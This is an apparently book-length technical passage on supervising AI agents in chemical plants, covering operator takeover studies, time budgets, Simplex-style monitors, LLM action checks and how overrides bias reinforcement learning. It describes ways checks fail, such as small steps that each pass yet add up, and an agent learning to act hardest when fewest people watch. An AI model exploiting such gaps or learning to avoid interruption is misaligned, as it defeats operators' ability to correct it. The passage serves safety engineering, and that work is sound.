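Watching the automation closely would help, but people are bad at it. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

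Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the automation's decisions. Companies install a computer because it can decide faster or process more variables than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. The agent on ENEOS Materials' distillation column poses this problem because it moves two valves together in ways its operators had not thought of. Bainbridge proposed that the computer use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient.

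Good control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose deposits slowly narrow the outlet pipe of the tank from the opening section. At first the pipe can carry 2.0 cubic metres a minute with the valve fully open, and this capacity falls by 0.1 each day. To compensate, the controller gradually opens the valve from 60 percent to 100 percent over eight days, which keeps the level at exactly two metres. The level starts to rise only after that, when an operator who takes over cannot open the valve any further. An alarm at a valve opening of 75 percent would have sounded after four days.

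### Experiments on returning to manual control

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested how the division of work between person and computer affects performance. Thirty students played a simulation in which they had to eliminate as many coloured boxes as possible before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The experiment had ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the screen, thought of options, chose one and carried it out.

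Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work manually for one minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze three times so that the researchers could ask what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

The students dealt with more boxes when the computer only helped carry out actions they had chosen than when they did everything by hand. They did worse when they and the computer thought of options together. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which also had 30 participants, found that taking people out of carrying out actions harmed their recovery after the automation failed.

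A later meta-analysis of 18 such experiments concluded that more automation can improve routine performance and lower workload but weakens awareness and recovery from failure. Johnson (2025), a conference paper on industrial systems, still relies on that conclusion. Awareness and recovery were most likely to suffer when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as every agent that writes setpoints or moves valves does.

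Individual experiments agree less than this summary suggests. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results of the few systematic studies as somewhat mixed, although researchers had assumed that a medium degree of automation would keep people involved while retaining most of the benefits. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They consider complex systems different in kind from simple ones and would rather derive design principles from studies of complex work.

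The short trials are another reason for caution. Kaber and Endsley's students expected failures and faced three in ten minutes, well within the half hour for which people can stay attentive. A plant operator might wait a year for one failure. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how long a real operator would take to notice that an agent had failed.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

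In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used a task much closer to plant work. Their 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, supervised a simulated plant that made formaldehyde from methanol and air. The simulator had 80 alarms, plus irrelevant ones meant to distract. Of the volunteers, 23 worked from on-screen procedures. The other 25 also had an AI system that identified the fault and recommended what to do.

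The system combined a probabilistic model of the plant with agents trained by reinforcement learning. For one fault, the model recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and an agent narrowed this to 5.6. If the agent's value had fallen outside the model's range, the participant would have seen only the range. The participants carried out every action themselves.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same simulator, faults and group sizes, so the two papers probably cover one experiment. It adds eye tracking and more detail on the plant's outcomes.

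In each run, part of the plant's conventional equipment failed. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank stopped, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup and slow a pump until the backup was running. The hardest fault was in the heat-recovery section. The participant had to call for a field operator and keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

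The table shows the average times, converted to minutes, for 21 participants in each group. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give no unit, but the runs lasted 15 to 18 minutes, so the original figures are almost certainly in seconds.

| Fault | First step, procedures only | First step, with AI advice | Correct adjustment, procedures only | Correct adjustment, with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 4.6 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
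| Nitrogen supply | 4.4 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Heat recovery | 3.2 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 11.3 |

For the two nitrogen faults, the group with advice took the first step, such as switching from automatic to manual, significantly sooner. It reached the correct adjustment significantly sooner only when the nitrogen supply failed. For the heat-recovery fault, neither difference was statistically significant.

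Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the advice reduced workload, but the evidence is weak. Overall workload scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The group with advice reported less frustration and had a lower average heart rate, but the heart-rate difference was only borderline significant.

The loss of awareness is somewhat clearer. When the researchers asked questions during the runs, the group with advice scored lower on monitoring and on intervention. A questionnaire after each run found no significant difference, perhaps because people are poor judges of what they have missed. Abbas and colleagues' results show that awareness decreased, although their abstract claims that it increased. Eye tracking showed that participants with advice looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures, which may explain the decrease. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that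 working through a procedure takes longer but gives people a better understanding of the situation.

Faster action didn't clearly make the plant safer. Abbas and colleagues found that outcomes such as shutdowns and reactor overheating were nearly the same in both groups. When many alarms arrived together, the group with recommendations became less accurate and reported a higher workload. The recommended cooling temperature also kept changing in this scenario, so participants had to follow it while dealing with the alarms. For such cases, Abbas and colleagues suggest either fully automating the response or leaving people to handle it without recommendations.

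None of this work tested whether operators could take over from a faulty agent. The faults were in conventional equipment, and Abbas and colleagues treated the agent's advice as optimal. A useful follow-up would have the agent control the nitrogen flow and, in some runs, set it to 1 cubic metre an hour instead of 5.6. The researchers could then measure how long participants took to notice and whether they stopped the agent. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published such an experiment for a process plant.

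Abbas and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict whether a participant would fail, based on the alarms, the process readings and the participant's actions. They report 95.8 percent accuracy for the scenario with many alarms. They propose that the system could ask for permission to automate the recovery when the model predicts failure. This might help an overloaded operator, but it would be dangerous if the agent had caused the trouble, because the system would be offering to return control to the faulty agent.

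### The time budget

Whether an operator can help depends on the process safety time, which starts when the fault occurs and not when the alarm sounds. Five steps have to fit into it:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{plant}} < t_{\text{safety}}$$

The alarm system detects a problem only when a measurement crosses its alarm limit. The operator then has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act, and the plant needs time to respond. If a process has a safety time of 12 minutes, all of these steps have to fit within it.

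| Step | Operator finds and corrects the fault | Operator stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 min | 3 min |
| Noticing | 2 min | 2 min |
| Diagnosis | 4 min | 1 min |
| Action | 1 min | 1 min |
| Plant response | 3 min | 3 min |
| Total | 13 min | 10 min |

Finding and correcting the fault takes the operator a minute too long, but stopping the agent leaves two minutes to spare because it only requires deciding that the agent is no longer trustworthy. That decision is enough only if the agent caused the problem and a fallback controller can then run the process. Without a fallback controller, as on the ENEOS column, the operator has to work out more of what went wrong.

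Basing the budget on average times is unsafe because individual times vary. The longer response allows seven minutes for noticing, diagnosis and action together. When the simulated pressure control failed, participants without advice took an average of 5.7 minutes to make the correct adjustment, which is within the limit if timing started at the alarm. But with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes, about 30 percent would have needed more than seven minutes if the times followed a bell curve. Experienced operators would probably diagnose the fault faster, though they might notice it later because they would not be expecting one.

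Some processes fail too quickly for a person to take over. If the tank's outlet valve jams shut, the tank overflows just two minutes after the alarm. In the simulated plant, the participants without advice needed more than three minutes on average for even the first step. Bainbridge thought operators could shut down a process manually if it could wait several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She argued that if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the process should not be built.

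Between these extremes, operators can save time by practising a response until they can do it without thinking. Stopping the agent is a good candidate because the action is the same for every fault in the agent. If stopping it also leaves the process in a safe state, the operator can diagnose the fault afterwards.

Alarm overload, as at Three Mile Island, can use up all the operator's time before diagnosis begins. If 20 alarms arrive at once and the operator spends 30 seconds on each, checking the one that points to the agent last, the operator reaches it after nine and a half minutes instead of the two minutes allowed for noticing the problem. Bainbridge recommended software that analyses alarms and directs the operator to the right part of the plant, because more flashing lights add to the confusion. Such software could group the alarms that follow a command from the agent and show that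 command at the top.

### What a one-in-ten credit assumes

Safety engineers often use layer of protection analysis to estimate the frequency of an accident. They multiply the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each safeguard fails. They commonly assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten, which is a convention and not a measurement of a particular operator. The figure applies only if the alarm is independent of the fault, the operator has enough time, and the operator has practised a clear procedure.

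Suppose that an agent malfunctions dangerously once a year, the operator fails to stop it one time in ten, and the protection system fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an accident is

$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ per year}$$

or once in 1,000 years. If the time budget doesn't fit, the operator contributes nothing and the frequency rises to once in 100 years. A plant that wants to support the 0.1 with its own evidence needs about 30 realistic drills without a failure, as in the calculation for the ENEOS column.

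The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose now that one dangerous malfunction in 20 comes from a false level reading, and that the agent, the operator's screen and the protection system all use the same sensor. In those cases neither safeguard works:

$$0.05 \times 1 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.051 \text{ per year}$$

The accident now happens about once in 20 years, or 50 times as often as the simple calculation predicts. Giving the protection system its own sensor restores its factor of 0.01 for the false readings:

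$$0.05 \times 1 \times 0.01 + 0.95 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0015 \text{ per year}$$

That is about once in 700 years, even though the operator still sees the false level. For this tank, a second sensor would improve safety far more than any reduction in the operator's reaction time.

A calculation of this kind includes the operator only as a safeguard that may fail. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, criticises specialists in the field for tending to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their usual solutions would work without it. Bainbridge made a related point that written procedures can't cover every situation, so operators have to fill the gaps. For example, a technician who hears an odd noise from a pump might stop the agent before any alarm sounds, preventing an accident that, in the calculation, only the protection system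 could have stopped. But operators who are free to act on a suspicion also stop agents that are working well.

### Needless takeovers

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She linked this to the value people place on their skill. Being able to take over gives them confidence and status, she wrote, while watching a machine is boring but still carries the responsibility. In a milder case, the ENEOS operators phoned about switching off an agent that seemed to be working properly.

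Even careful operators will make many needless takeovers, because they see far more good commands than bad ones. An agent that writes a setpoint every five minutes issues about 105,000 commands a year. If its operators misjudge one good command in 10,000 as dangerous, they will take over needlessly about ten times a year. With one dangerous malfunction a year, at least 10 of every 11 takeovers would be needless.

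Each of these takeovers carries some risk. If one manual takeover in 100 upsets the process badly enough to need the protection system, the needless ones add

$$10 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ accidents per year}$$

This equals the risk that remained in the original calculation, so the total doubles. If operators instead stop the agent and a sound fallback controller takes over, with a serious upset in only 1 of every 1,000 switches, the added risk falls to 0.0001.

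A takeover can be a good decision even if it proves unnecessary. Suppose stopping the agent costs 1,000 dollars in lost energy savings, while missing a dangerous fault costs 1 million dollars. Stopping then makes sense whenever the probability of a fault exceeds one in 1,000. An operator who follows this rule will usually find that there was no fault. A manager who reprimands operators for these false alarms will teach them to wait too long.

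Targets for keeping interventions low, like the one in the ENEOS trial, have the same effect. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) similarly note that fewer human interventions may lower costs, but withholding help that a robot needs can undermine safety.

Operators can also intervene too much by redoing the computer's work. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Engineers can reduce this work by telling operators what to check. For the tank, operators could check the level, the outflow and whether the setpoint is within its usual range, instead of every command in the log.

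### Keeping the skill alive

The usual reply to Bainbridge's argument is that operators can practise. She herself suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical.

How long operators need to practice manual control depends on the process. At the ENEOS column's old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, half an hour per shift would allow only about two adjustments. With three shifts a day, the column would still be under manual control 6 percent of the time, and the plant would lose about that share of the agent's steam savings. If five operators each ran the column for four hours once a month, they would each make about 16 adjustments per session, and the column would be under manual control less than 3 percent of the year. Longer sessions would also let operators see the results of their adjustments, which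 matters because Bainbridge argues that knowledge of how to control a process develops only through use and feedback.

Scheduled manual running maintains operators' ordinary control skills but gives them little practice with faults, because plants would schedule it for calm periods. Operators can practice handling faults on a simulator. A simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. Many plants with an agent already have a simulator, since engineers often train the agent on one. However, if the simulator models part of the process incorrectly, the agent and the operators may learn the same mistake.

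Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. With a learning agent, operators might be taught to stop it, confirm that the fallback controller has control, and compare the main readings with an independent measurement to catch any false reading.

Drills should test whether operators notice a failure as well as how they respond. If operators know that the agent will fail at 10:00, the drill can show how quickly they take over, but not whether they would have detected the failure. Drills should therefore use long simulator sessions, some with one fault at an unannounced time after at least an hour of normal running and others with no fault. This is better than making the real agent fail at random, because Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a computer whose failures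 have been artificially increased. The sessions with a fault show how long the slowest operators take, which is the figure needed for the time budget, and the other sessions show how often operators stop a healthy agent.

Training sessions cost money, and they seem hardest to justify when the agent works well. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

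## A simulated chemical plant: automatic checks on an agent's actions

Some faults leave an operator too little time to respond, so it makes sense for automatic devices to act first on dangers that engineers can specify in advance. The protection system already does this, usually by shutting the process down. Two other devices can often prevent the need for a shutdown. A monitor can replace the agent with the fallback controller while the process can still recover, and an action check can test each of the agent's commands before the plant carries it out.

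### Switching to a trusted controller

The best-known design for such a monitor is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) presents it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them runs the system. In a plant, the agent would be the high-performance controller, and the fallback controller would be the safe one.

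In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting. It may be impractical to prove that a fast, complicated sorting program always works, but it is easy to check whether a list is in order. A computer can run the fast program, check the result, and use a slow, proven program if the list is wrong or late. A valve command often can't be checked for correctness in this way, so the monitor does an easier test of whether the safe controller could still recover the plant after the command. If it could, the monitor allows the command, even if it isn't the best one.

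*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which respect every limit, from recoverable ones, from which the safe controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region *R* as the largest set of states for which

$$s\in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s))\in R \qquad\text{and}\qquad R\cap U=\varnothing$$

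Here *s* is the present state, *β(s)* is the safe controller's command, *f* gives the next state, and *U* is the set of unsafe states. The monitor must switch to the safe controller whenever the agent's next command could take the plant out of *R*, even if the plant is still well within its limits.

### The latest safe moment on a filling tank

Suppose the level in a tank is 10 cm below its limit and rising by 2 cm a minute. The fallback controller can stop the rise by closing the inlet valve, which takes three minutes. A monitor that waited for the level to reach the limit would switch to that controller after five minutes, and the level would go over the limit while the valve closed.

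The latest safe moment to switch is two minutes from now, when 6 cm remain, because the level rises by 2 × 3 = 6 cm while the valve closes. This assumes that the level reading is correct, that the valve starts to close at once, and that the level keeps rising at its full rate until the valve is completely shut. If the flow fell evenly as the valve closed and nothing left the tank, the level would rise only 3 cm and the switch could wait for three and a half minutes. The cautious full-rate assumption is better unless someone has tested the valve.

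A real monitor checks at intervals, and its sensor has some error. With a rate of rise *r*, a closing time *t<sub>c</sub>*, an interval *Δt* between checks and a sensor error of up to *e*, the monitor must switch when the measured distance to the limit is less than

$$d = r\,(t_c+\Delta t)+e = 2\times(3+1)+1 = 9\text{ cm}$$

for one check a minute and an error of 1 cm.

The rate *r* has to be the fastest rise the agent could cause, not the current one. If the agent could open the inlet further and make the level rise by 3 cm a minute, *d* would be 13 cm, and the monitor should already have switched. A tighter limit on the inlet therefore lets the agent stay in control longer.

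Phan and colleagues list three methods, the simplest of which is to add a margin for the next interval. The others are to simulate the agent's command one step ahead and to compute every state the plant could reach in that step.

### What the guarantee depends on

The monitor and the fallback controller have to keep working when the agent fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must run in every control cycle, and that the protection is lost if the operating system beneath them crashes. They should therefore run in the control system, not on the agent's computer.

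The checks also need correct sensor readings. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state of the plant. If the level sensor sticks at a reading 10 cm below the limit, the monitor never switches controllers.

Broken equipment can also invalidate the calculation. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the original design no longer works. If the tank's inlet valve jams open, the fallback controller can't stop the rise, however early it takes over.

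In the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues' design returns control to the agent automatically, either when a simulation predicts no further switch soon or when the plant is far enough from the boundary. On the tank, returning control at 9.5 cm would probably cause another switch a minute later, while returning it at 30 cm would not. They tested the design on systems including a simulated rover and an artificial pancreas, but not on an industrial plant.

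Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. In his example, a patient can press a button for more painkiller after surgery, and the equipment has to remain safe whatever the patient does. When an operator takes over from the agent, one unproven controller replaces another, which is a reason to keep the monitor running. But if the operator took over because of a stuck sensor, a monitor that uses the same sensor could block the command that would correct the problem in the tank. For manual commands, a warning from the monitor is probably better than a block, with the protection system as the hard limit.

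### An acetone plant with 20 faults

Calculating the recoverable region is practical for a tank but much harder for a whole plant, where many variables interact. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares action checks that don't use this region, on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. Liquid from the reactor goes to a distillation column. A condenser cools the vapour from the top of the column into liquid, which collects in a vessel called the reflux drum. One pump returns some of the liquid to the column, and another removes the rest as product.

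Eight conventional controllers run the process, and 11 independent protective functions act at fixed limits, six of them by stopping the plant. The protective functions use the simulation's true values, so false sensor readings can't affect them, although they could in any real plant.

The agent is a language model that acts when the software detects a fault. It can change setpoints and the feed rate, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling. It can't move valves directly or bypass the protective functions.

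Ten of the 20 scenarios have one fault, and the other ten have two or three. Most faults would stop the plant if nobody acted. In those scenarios, the faults last until at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped, so the agent can't succeed by waiting.

Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. An operator who stopped the agent as the fault began, and did nothing else, would get the same result. The protective functions would act as designed, but the plant would lose production. Vyas and Mercangöz assume each stop costs 20,000 dollars.

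### Five ways of checking an action

Every proposal first had to pass a basic test of whether it was correctly formatted and within the permitted range. One set of runs used only this test. Another added a second call to the same language model to check whether the proposal was sensible.

The digital-twin check copied the plant's state into a simulation and ran it 30 minutes ahead to find a proposal that would restore normal operation. If none would, the check could still select a proposal with a better predicted result than doing nothing.

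The deterministic check described in *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules from a framework that Misra and Vyas had both helped to write. The agent must submit a complete, structured record with its action, citing evidence from trusted plant data and naming the hazard. The action must also fit the agent's authority, the operating mode and the written procedure. Failing any one of these tests rules the action out. Misra and colleagues designed the rules for cases in which a model diagnoses a fault correctly but proposes an unacceptable action, such as one that relies on a suspect flow reading. They do not claim that the rules provide the formal guarantee of a verified Simplex design.

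The fifth method added a 30-minute simulation to these rules. It rejected any action predicted to cross a protective limit, and any that reduced the safety margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. For the tank in the opening section, with a normal level of 2.0 metres and a protection switch at 2.8, it is

$$m=\frac{2.8-\text{level}}{2.8-2.0}$$

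If the level would peak at 2.4 metres without action, the lowest margin is 0.5. An action with a predicted peak of 2.5 metres has a margin of about 0.38 and passes, while one with a predicted peak of 2.6 metres has a margin of 0.25 and fails.

### Which checks helped

The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. In most runs, the agent made one decision per fault, and another only if a new serious alarm or pump failure followed. In the runs labelled "repeated", it could act every five minutes while the fault lasted, and a language model also diagnosed the fault.

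| Language model | Basic test only | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

When the three more capable models made single decisions, they had between five and eight stops with checked actions and seven with the basic test alone. Nearly all of the improvement over the 18 stops without an agent therefore came from having an agent rather than from the checks. Much of the improvement was also simple to achieve. In eight of the 11 scenarios that most agents could rescue, a pump had failed and the agent could start a standby, which a conventional rule could also do.

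Checks made more difference when the agent was weak or could act repeatedly. For Llama, the smallest model, the fixed rules cut the stops from 13 to 7, probably more by prompting useful actions than by blocking bad ones. When a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without the rules, but with them it started the standby within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record and the feedback after a rejection may have guided it, though their experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the rules themselves.

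Having a second language model judge the agent's actions was the least reliable method. It made Llama's results worse, with 15 stops, and also worsened GPT-5 nano's results in the repeated runs, where it let through some actions that led to stops and rejected others that might have prevented them. The judge used the same model as the agent, so both could easily make the same mistake.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so small differences are hard to interpret. GPT-5 nano had two fewer stops with the fixed rules. If the rules had no effect and only two scenarios came out differently by chance, both would favour the rules one time in four. The same calculation for Llama's six fewer stops gives one in 64.

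Simulation can catch harmful actions that a range test allows, as a leak in the reflux drum showed. In a repeated run without further checks, the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint during the leak. The new setpoint was within its permitted range, but it made the controller remove more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes if the agent had done nothing. With the digital twin, the agent instead reduced the feed and the demand for reflux, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) notes that checks against encoded rules take little computation but do not account for how the process will change, while simulation catches more but takes longer.

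### When a check blocks a good action

With the fixed rules, Qwen3 had one more plant stop than with the basic test alone and saved 26,000 dollars less. The extra stop could be chance, but the reasons for rejection show how such a check can do harm. Many rejections were for faults in the record, such as procedure steps in the wrong order or a citation to evidence not in the trusted data. If the pump returning liquid to the column fails, the agent may correctly propose starting the standby but get the record wrong in all four permitted attempts. The standby then never starts, and the plant stops about seven minutes after the failure. A plant could require a much shorter record for an action this easy to reverse.

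Rejecting every action that is predicted to cross a limit can also be too strict. Suppose a tank will overflow in 10 minutes if nothing changes, and the agent's plan would delay this to 25 minutes. The fifth method would reject the plan because the tank still overflows within the 30-minute simulation. The digital twin could accept it because it gives someone 15 more minutes to reach the valve than doing nothing would. Checks that use a simulation should therefore compare each action with sending no command.

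Designers disagree about what should happen when every proposal fails. With the fixed rules, Vyas and Mercangöz send no new command and leave the conventional controllers running. In their earlier paper, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), they transfer control to a cautious fallback policy or a human operator after a set number of attempts. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), the safety system takes over when the time allowed for finding a plan runs out. A time limit is safer than a count of attempts, because four slow attempts could use up all the time the operator needs. Misra and colleagues also let the agent propose holding, checking a reading or calling a person as a valid action, so that it doesn't have to guess first.

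### Four cooling failures without a recovery

In four scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling. One scenario had no other fault, one also had a failed pump, and the remaining two each had two further faults. The vapour no longer condensed fast enough, so pressure rose and the drum began to empty. Without help, the plant stopped between 9 and 13 minutes after the first fault.

For each of these cases, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a list of single actions, including feed changes, standby pumps and emergency cooling. None kept the plant within its limits. Combinations of actions or extra equipment might have worked.

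Stopping the agent doesn't help in such a case, because the conventional controllers can't recover the plant either. A takeover also doesn't help if the operator is limited to the same single actions. The useful choices are to shut the plant down in an orderly way or have someone restore the cooling water. If neither happens in time, only the protection system is left. The agent should therefore call the operator at once instead of using the first few minutes on proposals that cannot work.

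### A perfect model and a paused clock

The experiment favoured the agents in two ways. The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current faults, whereas a model of a real plant is always somewhat wrong. The simulation also paused while the agent and the checks ran.

The pause matters most for the slower methods. Mistral with the digital twin took an average of 405 seconds per decision, or nearly seven minutes. In separate tests, the software needed about two minutes to detect a failed reflux pump. Detection and a decision would together take almost nine minutes, but the plant stops about seven minutes after this failure. GPT-5 nano with the fixed rules took 28 seconds, which would have left more than four minutes before the plant stopped.

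A second simulation study, *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), tested stronger language models without either advantage. It used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Accepted actions took effect after a three-minute delay, and the simulation used to check actions had no information about the actual disturbance.

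The main model, Claude Sonnet 5, kept the plant running in all 39 runs, while basic conventional control failed in 15. Removing the checks changed none of these outcomes, but the checks had rejected only three of the model's proposals, so they had little chance to make a difference. Even if the 39 runs were independent trials, the model's failure rate could still be as high as about 7 percent (the 95 percent upper bound). A fixed table of rules also prevented every stop, so the study doesn't show that the plant needed a language model to stay running.

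Across all four model configurations, three of 156 runs ended in a stop, and none of the three involved a rejected action. In two of them, the problem built up over a series of actions that each passed the check. On the tank, ten setpoint increases of 5 cm could each pass as a small step and together raise the level by half a metre. A limit on total change, like the one at the Korean air-handling plant, would catch this for one setpoint, but not when the agent spreads the changes over several.

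One of these two runs needed no intervention. The agents intervened in 42 of 60 such runs, usually without harm, but in this one their changes emptied a vessel until the plant stopped. An operator who noticed that the plant was steady before the agent acted could have prevented the stop by switching the agent off.

Neither study compared the agents with human operators or let a person stop them during a run. A trained operator might well have started the standby pumps just as reliably. It is also unknown whether an operator would have noticed the agent's mistake with the leaking drum in the 13 minutes before the plant stopped.

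## What a learning agent learns from being overridden

An override also changes the data an agent learns from. This matters if the agent keeps training in service or if engineers retrain it on the plant's logs. Overrides can lead the agent to avoid a good setting, and they can also keep it from learning that a setting is dangerous.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a numerical score for each step, such as the value of the product minus the cost of energy. The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into commands, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over time.

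### What the high setting earns

Suppose an agent can choose a high-output setting that earns 1.0 an hour or a cautious one that earns 0.7. Half the time, operators replace the high setting with manual running, which earns 0.2. After the agent has requested the high setting for 100 hours, the log contains 50 hours at 1.0 and 50 at 0.2.

If the training program credits each hour to the action the agent requested, the high setting appears to earn

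$$0.5\times1.0+0.5\times0.2=0.6$$

This is less than 0.7, so the agent abandons the high setting. If the program credits each hour to the action the plant carried out, the high setting earns 1.0 and the agent keeps requesting it.

The result the operators want depends on why they took over. If technicians were servicing a pump, there was nothing wrong with the high setting, and 1.0 is the right figure. If a reactor was starting to overheat, the high setting would have caused a shutdown in 5 percent of hours without the operators, with a loss of 10 each time. The high setting's real value is then about 1.0 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 an hour. The log still shows 1.0 for the action carried out, because the operators prevented every shutdown.

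Crediting the requested action leads to the right choice here, but only by luck. The high setting's apparent reward of 0.6 depends on how often operators step in and how little manual running earns, not on how dangerous the setting is. If operators stepped in only a quarter of the time, the high setting would appear to earn 0.8 and the agent would keep it.

The agent can also learn when operators step in. If they override the high setting half the time by day but never at night, that setting appears to earn 0.6 by day and 1.0 at night. An agent that takes the time of day as an input would then run the plant hardest at night, when the fewest people are watching.

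### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) set out to keep interruptions from influencing what an agent learns in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In their example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them inside, but people have to shut it down and carry it in whenever it rains. The robot may learn to stay inside, although the rain has nothing to do with its task.

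An agent is called safely interruptible if its policy approaches the one that would be best with no further interruptions. This must hold regardless of the situations in which people interrupt the agent and what they make it do instead.

Whether an agent meets the definition depends on how it values the future. Many algorithms estimate *Q(s, a)*, the total reward to expect after action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target made up of the reward *r* just received and the value of the next state *s′*, discounted by a factor *γ*. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets:

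$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning assumes that the best available action will come next, even when a different one does. It is off-policy, so it can learn the value of one policy from data produced by another. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy in use, and during an interruption it learns from the operator's next action.

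Suppose raising the plant to high output takes an hour, and that hour earns 0.7. The next hour earns 1.0, or 0.2 if operators take over, which they do half the time. Without discounting, Q-learning values the decision to raise output at 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7. Sarsa values it at 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Two cautious hours earn 1.4, so the Q-learning agent raises output and the Sarsa agent doesn't.

Orseau and Armstrong's modified Sarsa updates its estimate using the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen next, even if an operator chose a different one. Its estimate is also 1.7 once the agent has stopped experimenting.

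The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. A plant doesn't fit these assumptions, because its readings are continuous and it can suffer damage that no later action repairs.

To leave room for all this trying, the theory also lets the agent ignore some interruptions. The chance that pressing the button takes effect starts below 1 and rises towards it. One schedule that satisfies the proof is

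$$\theta_t = 1-\frac{c}{\log t}$$

where *t* counts the agent's steps and *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1, about 7 percent of presses would still have no effect after a million steps, or nine and a half years at one step every five minutes. No plant could accept such a stop button. If the button always works and operators always press it in a certain state, the agent never finds out what its own action there would have earned, so engineers have to supply that experience from a simulator.

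Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers chose the right reward. If the reward leaves out the overheating, a safely interruptible agent will keep returning to the dangerous setting however often operators stop it. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. They also leave open how to handle scheduled stops, such as planned maintenance at a plant, which the agent should take into account so that it can prepare.

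### Requested and executed actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that Q-learning ignores overrides when the training program receives the executed action. If the program instead receives the action the agent requested, the override looks like part of the plant's behaviour, and the agent learns to allow for it. The paper also shows that whether an algorithm ignores overrides doesn't depend only on whether it is on-policy or off-policy, since a version of Sarsa much like Orseau and Armstrong's is on-policy and ignores them too.

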